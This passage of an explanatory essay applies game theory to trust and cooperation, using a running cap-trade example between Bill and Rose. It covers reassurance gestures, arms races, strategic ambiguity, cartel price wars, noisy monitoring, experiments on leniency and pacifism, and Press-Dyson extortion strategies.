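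2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

When t is 1/3, α can be anything from 2/3 to 2, but when t is 0.1, it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd's main conclusion is that some suitable gesture exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the less they trust each other, the smaller the gesture has to be and the more precisely they have to choose it.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly students, play this game for money with different stakes and levels of trust. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. First-round cooperation was also a better sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made up less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and almost 85 per cent at the highest.

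But the effect was much weaker than the model predicts. Even with a two-in-three chance that the other player was trustworthy, at most 54 per cent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round. When the chance was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Many players were too pessimistic about their partners and lost money by refusing to risk cooperating. Experienced diplomats might do better, but they don't know the exact odds and payoffs, as these players did.

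Governments also have fewer suitable gestures than the model assumes. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that good intentions are harder to prove than resolve. A resolved leader loses nothing by binding himself to carry out a threat, but a peaceful government that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to its rival. The public is also less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat.

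### Arms races that neither side wants

Two sides can arm out of fear even if each is almost certain that the other is peaceful. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows this in a model where each side knows only its own cost of arming. Suppose, for example, that each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A side gains 5 minus its cost if only it arms, and loses 125 if only the other side arms.

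Only sides with a cost below 5 would arm whatever the other did. They make up 5 per cent of the possible types, but everyone else has to allow for them. Given a 5 per cent chance that the other side will arm, arming pays for anyone with a cost below

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 125 = 11.

That makes the chance 11 per cent, which gives sides with slightly higher costs a reason to arm. The chance keeps rising, to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, until every side arms whatever its cost, even though nobody in this chain has misunderstood anything. In general, let F(c) be the share of sides whose cost is c or less, and d the loss from being the only one unarmed. An arms race is certain if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost. If sides with low costs are rare enough, the chain can stop early.

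Talking can interrupt the chain, even though each side has a motive to sound peaceful because it wants the other to stay unarmed. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each side sends either a friendly or a hostile message before deciding whether to arm. Sides with high costs of arming send the friendly message sincerely. Those with the lowest costs also send it, but in the hope of being the only one to arm. Those in between, who mainly want to match the other side's choice, send the hostile message. If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, because each knows that the other isn't determined to. If one is hostile and the other friendly, both arm. If both are friendly, only sides with the lowest costs arm.

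With the costs above, this raises the chance that neither side arms from zero to about 44 per cent. If being the only one armed were worth 0.5 instead of 5, so that only one side in 200 would arm regardless, the chance would be about 73 per cent. Talk helps here because most sides would rather leave each other alone. It would not help if each preferred to strike even when it expected the other to hold back.

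### When doubt works better than openness

Openness about weapons can also encourage an arms build-up. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a strong country that might attack a weak one, which can try to acquire advanced weapons. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the strong country's leader would attack in any case and a 50 per cent chance that he never would. There is a 40 per cent chance that he is an opportunist, who would attack only if he thought the weak country was unlikely to be armed. If attacked, the weak country loses 10 if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed.

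If inspectors reveal the truth, the weak country can expect to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 without weapons and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 with them, so having them is worth 4.4. If it refuses inspections, its weapons can't affect the decision to attack, because potential attackers don't know whether they exist. The weapons then only reduce the damage from an attack by 4, and an attack happens at most half the time, so they are worth at most 2. Refusing inspections therefore gives the country less reason to arm, while the possibility that it is armed may still deter some opportunists.

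Ambiguity can leave both countries better off if the weak one would otherwise arm. If weapons are too expensive for the weak country anyway, the strong one does better with inspections. Ambiguity can also lead an opportunist to attack an armed country that he would have left alone had he known it was armed. Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he thought that admitting it had none would encourage his enemies to attack, but an American-led coalition invaded in 2003 anyway. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, identifies another motive for ambiguity, which arises when one enemy would attack a country if it was weak and another would strike first if it was becoming strong.

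These arguments concern hidden capabilities, such as the number of spare caps Bill has. He still has to make the threat itself known.

### When restraint looks like weakness

One objection to this caution is that some opponents are aggressive. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of its own. British leaders knew they might be wrong about Hitler but thought the risk worth taking. Five years later his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany's enemies had "left us alone and let us slip through the risky zone". Jervis observes that British leaders had learned from the First World War to look for legitimate grievances behind a rival's hostility. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only limited changes.

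An apparently friendly response may also mean little if it comes from a country that is still weak. Yoder points out that a rising power has a strong reason to cooperate until it can safely stop, whatever it wants in the long run. He thinks this helps explain why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s.

Showing how much one values cooperation can also invite blackmail. French president Charles de Gaulle won concessions from his partners in the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, by threatening to break up the bloc. If Rose needed the trade more than Bill did, his threat to end it would likewise give him power over her.

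People have used the Peloponnesian War to argue for both caution and firmness. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power made the war inevitable. He also reported a speech in which Sparta's Corinthian allies complained that Sparta had waited while its enemy doubled in strength. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model of arms races can't settle this debate, because it assumes that mutual fear is the problem.

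A government that can't tell which kind of opponent it faces often does best by preparing to defend itself. In the 1930s, strong fortifications would have given a satisfied Germany little to fear and still offered some protection against Hitler. But fortifications can't protect distant allies. France had promised to defend countries in Eastern Europe, and it could keep that promise only if it was able to attack Germany.

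### Distrust between groups

Displays of strength are more likely to do harm between groups than between individuals, because groups tend to start with less trust. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, review decades of research and conclude that reciprocity, empathy and a sense of safety make cooperation easier for two people than for groups. People often mistrust another group before they have any experience of it, so they favour their own. The other group notices this favouritism, which gives it evidence for its own distrust.

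If Bill and Rose were negotiating for two rival villages, her initial belief might well fall between the thresholds of 17 and 44 per cent, the range in which his stall would end the trade. The review offers a theory of why trust differs but gives no figure for how much lower to set that belief. It does give a reason to be cautious about applying to governments the high rates of cooperation found between pairs of people in the laboratory.

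Small kindnesses seem to help individuals more than one would expect from Kydd's model. In experiments that Van Lange and Bergmann describe, people choose from several identical items and one unique one, such as two green apples and a red one. When they believe that someone else will choose after them, about 70 per cent or more leave the unique item. People who do this also receive more cooperation from their partners when cooperating requires a sacrifice. An untrustworthy person could easily leave the red apple, so such gestures may build trust for reasons other than Kydd's.

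### Displays that deter without provoking

To deter Rose without frightening her, Bill should make his threat conditional on what she does. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If Rose expects Bill to end the trade whatever she does, she may as well keep her cap now.

Bill's preparations should also be in proportion to what he has to protect. In January 1939 the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional weapons were for. Bill could save some spare caps so that he could bear a break in the trade, which would make his threat easier to carry out. But the savings would also make it easier for him to cheat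 Rose. If they raised his payoff without the trade from 1 to more than about 2.67 a month, he would do better to cheat her even at a δ of 0.75.

A display is less alarming if it would be useless for a first strike. When Jervis was writing, land-based nuclear missiles could destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate for that but could still hit cities in retaliation. A side that built more submarine missiles therefore strengthened its deterrent without threatening the other's. Spare caps in a cupboard have a similar advantage over a stall in Rose's town, because Bill can't use them to take her customers.

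A warning that looks like the start of an attack can be disastrous. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American ship used depth charges to try to make a Soviet submarine surface. NonZeroSumJames writes in *Bayesian Games with Nukes* that the captain could not tell whether this was a warning or an attack and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Two of the three senior officers agreed to fire it, but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

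Finally, Bill should give Rose a reason to expect his cooperation. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, which therefore had no reason to strike first. Bill could go further by leaving a deposit worth 3 with a neighbour, who would pay it to Rose if she sent a cap and he kept his. Even with the stall, her loss from being cheated would then return to its original level, so she would again need to be only 17 per cent confident that he would cooperate. An honest trader would expect to get the deposit back.

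## When acts are misread: noise and the length of punishment

A grim trigger ends the trade after one defection, even if that defection was a mistake. Suppose Bill and Rose both mean to cooperate, but in any month each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to send a cap. The chance that neither slips is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance that at least one does is 0.0975. On average, the first slip comes after about ten months (1/0.0975). More than half of such pairs will have stopped cooperating within seven months, and only about one in twelve will still be cooperating after two years.

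Tit for tat also works badly, because one mistake starts a long exchange of retaliation. If mistakes can go either way, so that a trader sometimes sends a cap he meant to keep, two traders following tit for tat each cooperate only half the time in the long run and average 2 a month, however rare the mistakes are.

### An alarm that both sides can see

The traders could limit the damage by punishing for a fixed time and then starting again. Suppose a postal clerk tells them both each month whether anything seems to have gone wrong, and they agree to act only on his report. He raises a false alarm with probability p if both send their caps, and an alarm with a higher probability q if one cheats. After an alarm, both keep their caps for N months and then resume trading. The payoffs in the table are now averages that allow for lost parcels.

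On the normalised scale, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, let v be the average value of following this plan. This month's payoff has a weight of 1 − δ, and the future has a weight of δ:

v = (1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)v + pδᴺv].

The last term is smaller than the one before it because, after an alarm, the traders wait N months before they get v again. Solving for v gives

v = (1 − δ)/[1 − δ(1 − p) − pδᴺ⁺¹].

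A trader who cheats once gains g this month and raises the chance of an alarm from p to q. The plan is stable if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)(1 − δᴺ)v.

The next table applies this to the cap trade with δ at 0.9 and p at 0.05. Cheating once gains 1 point, so a punishment deters cheating if the expected loss is at least 1 point.

| Length of punishment | Value of cooperation kept | Average payoff per month | Expected loss if q = 1 | Expected loss if q = 0.5 |
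|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96% | 2.91 | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| Two months | 92% | 2.84 | 2.99 | 1.42 |
| Five months | 84% | 2.69 | 5.91 | 2.80 |
| Permanent | 69% | 2.38 | 11.79 | 5.59 |

If the clerk catches every cheat, a one-month punishment is enough to deter cheating, and a permanent one wastes almost a third of what cooperation is worth. If he misses half of them, one month no longer deters cheating, but two months do. The traders do best with the shortest punishment that still deters, because every extra month adds to what they lose each time there is a false alarm.

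Permanent punishment always deters most, so if it fails, no shorter punishment will work. When q is 1, permanent punishment deters as long as δ(1 − p) is at least g/(1 + g). This is the earlier patience threshold, with false alarms counted as another way for the trade to end. When q is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, permanent punishment fails once false alarms occur in more than about 30 per cent of honest months.

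Patience can't remove the cost of false alarms altogether. Let L be the value the traders lose after an alarm. To deter cheating, δ(q − p)L has to be at least (1 − δ)g, and in an honest month the traders can expect to lose δpL. If L is only just large enough, then

v = 1 − pg/(q − p).

When p is 0.05, this is 97 per cent of full cooperation if q is 1 and 94 per cent if q is 0.5. The formula doesn't contain δ, so however patient the traders are, they can't exceed these levels if both keep their caps as the punishment.

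### Price wars in which nobody cheats

The best-known model of this kind is about a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less to keep the price high. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) assume that each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that a firm has cheated by selling more than its share, or only that customers wanted less that week.

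The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce their ordinary competitive amounts for a fixed number of periods and then return to the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the gain from selling a little more equals the expected loss from the added risk.

Since cheating doesn't pay, no firm cheats, and weak demand sets off every price war. The firms know this but still have to fight, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without starting a price war. Once a war starts, joining in is also each firm's best reply to the others. But all of them would gain by agreeing to skip it, and they wouldn't have to forgive a cheater to do so, so the plan is open to Farrell and Maskin's objection about renegotiation.

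In Green and Porter's model, price wars hold a cartel together. Green and Porter used this result to challenge the common view that governments needn't act against industries with repeated price wars because the cartels there were already falling apart. The most profitable cartel in the model also keeps its price below the full monopoly level, because a smaller temptation to cheat allows wars to be rarer and shorter.

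The model applies to a narrow range of industries, because the firms must sell the same product and be unable to tell who cheated or to punish one firm alone. If buyers award contracts by sealed bids and announce the winners, the firms can see any cheating directly and don't need price wars.

### The railroad cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly in the 1880s, before the United States had a law against cartels, and trade papers published its weekly figures. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used the figures for 1880 to 1886 to test whether prices switched between collusion and competition. He found two pricing regimes, with much higher prices in the collusive one.

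In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013), the railroads were in price wars for 82 of the 328 weeks by Porter's method and 125 by contemporary press reports. The wars were unevenly spread, as the press reported none in 1880 but described the cartel as stable for only 12 weeks of 1885. Green and Porter give an example close to Porter's estimates, in which a war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

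A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also produce two regimes, so finding them doesn't confirm Green and Porter's theory. Their model further predicts that price wars follow unexpectedly weak demand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested this by letting the chance of a war depend on recent events, and found "some support" for it. Unexpected changes in demand seemed to set off wars. He found little sign that wars followed unusual shifts in the railroads' market shares, which might have suggested cheating.

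Ellison also tested a rival theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which firms in a cartel are most tempted to cheat when demand is high but about to fall, because they have a lot to gain now and less to lose later. He found little evidence that this caused the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using data on grain prices. Wars followed errors in traders' forecasts of the New York price, although predictable seasonal changes did affect how much the railroads charged while they were cooperating.

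Porter's own estimates fit Green and Porter's model poorly. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the railroads' pricing on a scale from 0, for perfect competition, to 1, for a full monopoly. Porter's estimate for the cooperative periods was about 0.34, roughly what the firms would have charged without a cartel. In the model, firms price this way during price wars. Ellison's revised estimate was 0.85, which fits the model much better.

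This is good evidence that bad luck can start a price war, but it can't show that no railroad ever cheated, since a firm could cheat without greatly changing its market share. The evidence also comes from a single legal cartel. Many later cartels tried to get better information so that they would need fewer price wars. In the early 1990s, for example, the main producers of citric acid reported their sales every month to an executive at one of the firms.

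### Rarer alarms and harsher punishments

Green and Porter chose a simple form of punishment and asked when it would work. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a way to find the best plan of any form, most fully in a 1990 paper. They treat a plan as a current action for each player and a promise about the future that depends on the signal. A set of promised values is "self-generating" if the players can deliver each value in it by acting now in a way that nobody wants to depart from, and then keeping further promises from the same set. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium payoff.

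For example, for the one-month punishment with δ = 0.9, p = 0.05 and q = 1, the set contains two values, 0.957 and 0.861. The traders get 0.957 by cooperating now and promising 0.957 after a quiet month or 0.861 after an alarm. They get 0.861 by keeping their caps now and promising 0.957 whatever the clerk reports. Neither trader gains by deviating from either step, so nobody has to check the infinitely many later months.

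This method showed that the best plan only ever needs to promise one of two continuations, the best equilibrium or the worst. Punishing harshly on strong but rare evidence is usually better than punishing mildly on weak evidence. Suppose the clerk's usual alarm goes off in 5 per cent of honest months and catches half of all cheating. The traders must then punish for two months, and they keep 92 per cent of the value of cooperation. If they instead act only on his serious suspicions, which arise in 0.5 per cent of honest months and 20 per cent of months with cheating, they catch fewer cheats and must punish for four months, but they keep 98 per cent. An alarm is now 40 times as likely after cheating as after honest trade, up from 10 times.

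Other MIT OpenCourseWare slides explain that in Green and Porter's market, the best plan may also need a trigger for ending a price war. The firms can punish more harshly by flooding the market, but each would rather leave that to the others. They can prevent such shirking by ending the war only after the price falls low enough to suggest that every firm took part.

Punishment wastes less if the signal shows who probably cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that firms can then often avoid price wars by moving market share from the suspect to the others. In the cap trade, the pair loses 4 points in total in a month when both keep their caps, but 2 in a month of penance by the suspect.

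### When each side sees something different

When a clerk reports to both traders, each at least knows what the other is about to do. Without him, Bill and Rose each have only a private sign of what the other did, so they may disagree about whether punishment is due.

Suppose each sign is wrong 5 per cent of the time, δ is 0.9, and Bill is certain that Rose follows grim trigger. In January he gets a bad sign. He knows it is a mistake, because grim trigger starts by cooperating. There is a 95 per cent chance that Rose got a good sign about him and will send her cap in February. From February on, he can expect a total of about 20.5 if he ignores the bad sign and then goes back to following grim trigger, but only about 13 if he carries out the punishment. He therefore ignores it, but if Rose foresees this, she can keep her cap in January without being punished for it.

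In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) therefore note that two players who are both sure to follow grim trigger are not in equilibrium when signals are private. Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody cheated, but they all see the same low price, so each expects the others to fight. Bill's signal is private, so he has no such reason to expect Rose to stop.

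One solution, which Tadashi Sekiguchi proposed in 1997, is for each player to start by defecting with some probability. A bad sign is then real evidence that the other side is defecting, and punishing makes sense. Another is to forgive at random. Suppose Bill always sends a cap after a good sign and sends one 59 per cent of the time after a bad sign. If Rose keeps her cap, she saves 1. But she also raises the chance of a bad sign by 90 percentage points, and a bad sign brings a 41 per cent chance of losing a cap worth 3 to her next month. With δ at 0.9, her expected loss is

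0.9 × 0.9 × 0.41 × 3 ≈ 1.

Rose therefore does equally well by sending her cap or keeping it, whatever she believes Bill has seen. Game theorists call such strategies "belief-free". If both traders use this one, they cooperate about 97 per cent of the time and average 2.93 a month, slightly more than they got with the clerk's alarms and a one-month punishment. The weakness is that Rose has no positive reason to cooperate, and Bill has to randomise at exactly the right rate.

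The traders could also tell each other what they saw, but a punishment that benefits the punisher gives him a reason to lie. Bill gains from the one-month penance, so he would benefit from claiming that a cap never arrived. Dvorak and Fehrler point out that he will report honestly only if punishing leaves him exactly as well off as continuing to trade.

Noise also makes penance harder to enforce. An offender who refuses to make amends may still produce a good signal by luck. For this reason, one round of penance was not enough with the payoffs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment when signals were public, and Dvorak and Fehrler had to add a round in which both players defect.

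Noise raises the amount of trust each side needs even before the first trade. In the cap trade at a δ of 0.9, a 6 per cent chance that Bill follows grim trigger was enough for Rose without noise. According to Dvorak and Fehrler's formulas, she needs a chance of about 12 per cent if signals are wrong one time in twenty. If they are wrong one time in five, she needs 39 per cent when signals are private and 49 per cent when they are public.

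### Slow to anger

People seem to adapt to noise without working any of this out. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main versions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version.

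Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish *leniency*, which means not retaliating after a first defection, from *forgiveness*, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. In the versions with a gift of 8 points, they also tried a lower error rate and no errors.

| Chance of error | Cooperated in all rounds | Lenient after a first defection | Forgave after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
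| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A moderate amount of noise did not reduce cooperation, because people became much more tolerant. Many said they had assumed a first defection was an error. It is unclear why they were slightly less tolerant at the higher error rate.

The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each one would do against that mix. The table gives expected points per game when errors occurred one time in eight.

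| Strategy | Gift of 3 | Gift of 4 | Gift of 5 | Gift of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

Tit for two tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, earned almost a quarter more than grim trigger when the gift was 8. Forgiveness alone, as in tit for tat, avoided most of grim trigger's losses, and so did leniency alone, as in the patient version of grim trigger. But the games averaged only about eight rounds, and a longer game would give patient grim trigger more time to be triggered by mistake.

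Tolerance was a bad idea with a gift of 3, where no cooperative equilibrium exists. Always defecting earned the most, and grim trigger did better than any of the more tolerant strategies in the table. People seemed to recognise this, since they were lenient after only 29 per cent of first defections in that version.

Kindness doesn't seem to explain the results, since how much money people gave away in a separate task did not predict how lenient they were. FORRT, an open-research project that tracks replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of the study.

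Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette found similar results in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), which compared perfect, public and private signals. People cooperated under all three, and used more lenient and more complicated strategies when the signals were noisy. Private signals therefore hinder cooperation less in practice than the theory suggests, at least in short games between students.

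Talking helps too, but under noise one conversation may not be enough. When Dvorak and Fehrler let people talk only before a game, cooperation started high and then fell steadily. It stayed higher when people could also talk between rounds. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, which had no noise, talking between rounds made almost no difference.

### Better evidence, less tolerance

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether clearer evidence of cheating increases cooperation. Their 144 student participants could chat before each game. Each player's public signal was wrong one time in five. In one treatment the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same choice, so different signals proved that one of them had defected.

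With g and l at 0.8 and a δ of 0.8, players with matching signals could in theory sustain cooperation by following grim trigger and punishing only when the signals differed. With independent signals, no cooperative equilibrium existed. Yet people cooperated 78 per cent of the time with matching signals and 79 per cent with independent ones.

Many players did understand the clearer evidence, and an estimated 40 per cent followed the grim trigger based on differing signals, but they used the evidence to punish. When a cooperator's own signal was good and the partner's was bad, only 33 per cent of players cooperated in the next round, compared with 79 per cent when the same signals left room for doubt. Cooperation also fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, instead of 9. Some players defected in either treatment, and once their partners could be sure of it, those following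 a grim trigger never cooperated with them again.

With independent signals, an estimated 76 per cent of players cooperated whatever signal they saw. Bao and colleagues can't fully explain this, but suggest the chat may have made players care more about each other. Cooperating unconditionally worked because few players took advantage of it.

### Cheating that looks like an accident

Each allowance for error also lets some deliberate cheating go unpunished. If Bill follows tit for two tats, Rose can keep her cap every other month without retaliation, because he never sees two defections in a row. She then averages 3.5 a month, and he averages 1.5.

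The punishment based on the clerk's alarms can fail in the same way. Suppose he catches only half of all cheating and the traders punish for one month. With δ at 0.9, Rose averages 3.07 if she cheats in every normal month and 2.91 if she trades honestly. When she cheats, Bill gets only 0.31 a month, less than he would get without trade. With a two-month punishment, Rose would get 2.62 by cheating and 2.84 by trading honestly.

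Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects reported plans like these. They would cooperate at first and then defect, hoping their partners would blame the computer. Others defected first to take advantage of lenient partners. But the researchers found no clear sign that such strategies were common, perhaps because they gained players so little. With a gift of 8, a player who defected once and then followed tit for two tats would have earned 29.73 points, compared with 29.67 for following it from the start. Cheats may try harder when more money is at stake. In one price-fixing cartel, an internal memo told staff to hide 1,000 tons of sales.

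### Punishing only after a test

Bill could catch a disguised cheat by keeping a record over many months instead of judging each month separately. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) propose that players agree on how often each should take each action and use a statistical test to check whether the record fits. They cooperate until the test finds enough evidence of cheating, and then punish forever. Anti-doping authorities do something similar when they track athletes' blood values over years and ban them only if natural variation becomes an implausible explanation.

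Suppose an honest trader fails to deliver a cap in 5 per cent of months, and Bill is worried about a cheat who fails to deliver half the time. He keeps a score that starts at 1. Each missing cap multiplies it by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each delivered cap multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the score reaches 100, he stops trading for good. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that an honest trader's score has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, however long the trade lasts. If Rose keeps every other cap from the start, her score goes 10, 5.3, 53, 28, 277, and Bill catches her in the fifth month.

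But Rose can build up credit. If she sends her cap every month for a year, her score falls to about 0.0005. She can then keep every other cap for more than a year, eight in all, before Bill catches her. This is why Capitaine and colleagues' continuous test, which also limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, deters only people who cheat at a steady rate.

Their alternative divides the relationship into blocks and tests each one separately, so that good behaviour in one block doesn't excuse cheating in the next. It deters changing patterns of cheating and is subgame perfect in a slightly relaxed sense that ignores very unlikely histories, but it doesn't limit the chance of eventually punishing an honest player. If Bill ended the trade after any calendar year with four or more missing caps, an honest trader's risk of losing the trade would be about 0.2 per cent in one year and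 4 per cent over twenty.

Both methods need players patient enough to care about a punishment that may be far off, and both sustain payoffs that are only close to the agreed ones. Under Bill's yearly rule, if no caps were missing by December, Rose could keep that month's cap at no risk. Bill could prevent this by lowering the limit, but he would then end the trade more often over parcels that really were lost.

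## Why unconditional trust invites exploitation, and how to extend trust safely

If Bill gave up punishment altogether, he would never end the trade over a lost parcel. Suppose he sends his cap every month whatever Rose does, and she knows it. She gets 3 a month by sending hers and 4 by keeping it. Keeping it doesn't put his later caps at risk, so she has no reason to cooperate, however patient she is. With δ at 0.9, keeping her cap every month is worth 40 to her and cooperating is worth 30. If Bill followed grim trigger, keeping her cap every month would be worth only 13.

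Rose would cooperate for years with a partner who followed grim trigger, but only concern for Bill would stop her from exploiting him now. When she keeps her cap, she gains 1 and he loses 3, so she would still send it if she cared about his payoff at least a third as much as her own. Bill can therefore trust a close friend unconditionally, but not someone decent who mostly looks after her own interests.

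He also has to consider that Rose might always defect. The table shows his total payoff if she does, with δ at 0.9.

| Bill's strategy | Bill's total | Loss compared with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 0 |
| Grim trigger or tit for tat | 9 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 |

Grim trigger limits his loss to one cap. If he always cooperates and Rose keeps defecting, he loses 1 every month, and the more he values the future, the greater the total loss is to him. Against a partner who never defects, the two strategies give the same result. Unconditional cooperation does better than grim trigger only if Rose sometimes defects by mistake or as a test, and a more forgiving threat would also work in most of those cases.

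### Experiments with pacifists

People might treat a pacifist better than this arithmetic suggests, out of shame or admiration. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970) describes a game that Shure, Meeker and Hansford used to test this in 1965. Two players each had to send a five-unit message through a channel with room for six units, so only one could succeed at a time. Whoever got through first could control the rest of the game. The experimenters simulated one player, who always let the other go first and never retaliated.

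When the pacifist explained his intentions, some people stopped dominating him. Others continued and thought he was trying to embarrass or deceive them.

Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, compared unconditional with conditional cooperation. They recruited 192 people in New York to play a series of prisoner's dilemmas for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10 cents, mutual defection cost each 10, and a player who defected on a cooperator won 20 while the cooperator lost 20. The normalised values of g and l are both 0.5, as in the cap trade.

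Participants thought they were playing another person, but in most rounds they faced a fixed programme. One programme always cooperated and another played tit for tat. The table shows the average number of cooperative choices in the first 30 rounds for five versions of the game.

| Version | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, ordinary payoff table | 17.2 | 21.7 |
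| Three players | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Two groups of three | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| "Give the other 10" or "take 10 and cost the other 20" | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| "Take 10" or "take 20 and cost the other 30" | 26.2 | 13.5 |

At these averages, the unconditional cooperator would have lost about 85 cents over 30 rounds of the ordinary game, while the participant made $4.28. A tit-for-tat player can never end up more than 40 cents behind the other player, which is the gap created by a single unanswered defection.

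Responses to the unconditional cooperator varied widely. In the ordinary game, one person cooperated once in 30 rounds and another cooperated every time. Tit for tat rewards only cooperation, but Keiffer and Deutsch explain that unconditional cooperation rewards whatever behavior a person happens to start with, so it gives an exploiter no reason to change.

The last row reverses the pattern. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that describing defection as taking 20 and costing the other player 30 made it look greedy, so most people began by cooperating and the pacifist's response encouraged them to continue. They had no data to confirm this. Each average comes from only six players or groups, so the general advantage of conditional cooperation is more reliable than any single comparison.

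Other experiments support that advantage. Keiffer and Deutsch report that Leonard Solomon found in 1960 that participants cooperated most with, and felt friendliest towards, a partner who matched their behaviour. O'Grady had 120 people play 150 rounds, and they cooperated more with a partner who responded to their choices than with one who didn't. But in a smaller follow-up, women cooperated more with the unresponsive partner. Downing and Ritter (1976), in *Effects of Contingencies on Cooperative Responding in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used a game in which players expected electric shocks. Participants' cooperation rose over time when the partner copied their last move, and fell when the partner's moves did not depend on theirs.

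A player can sometimes keep exploitation from being rewarded without retaliating. In a 1967 experiment by Deutsch and others, the most successful strategy did this, and it produced more cooperation than either punishment or altruism. Such a strategy requires a defensive move that protects one player without hurting the other. The cap trade has no such move, because Bill can protect himself only by keeping his cap, which denies it to the other player.

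*The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution* (Reychler, 1979) tested eight variables that together explained more than half of the variation in opponents' behaviour. Pacifism reduced exploitation most when little "human distance" separated the two sides, the opponent understood the pacifist's intentions and had to justify their own behaviour afterwards, and a partial third party was present. The opponent's image of the pacifist was one of the strongest influences. In Leiden University's *Give peace a chance* (2024), the psychologist Lennart Reddmann observes that even when a peaceful approach reduces conflict, the attacking side may benefit most from it.

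### Extortion by a partner who partly cooperates

An exploiter can do better than defecting every month by giving Rose just enough to keep her interested. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (William Press and Freeman Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can fix how the two share the gains from cooperation, whatever the other does.

Here is an example in the cap trade. Bill never sends a cap in the month after Rose has kept hers. In the month after she has sent hers, he sends his 60 per cent of the time. Each cap costs its sender 1 and is worth 3 to the person who receives it. If Rose sends hers in a share x of all months, Bill sends his in a share 0.6x, and their long-run averages are

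Rose: 1 − x + 3 × 0.6x = 1 + 0.8x

Bill: 1 − 0.6x + 3x = 1 + 2.4x.

Compared with not trading, Bill always gains three times as much as Rose. She does best by sending her cap every month, which gives her 1.8 and him 3.4. He makes no explicit threat, and she might take him for a careless trader who often forgets. If she discounts the future, she will keep sending her cap only if 0.6 × 3 × δ is at least 1, so δ has to be at least 0.56.

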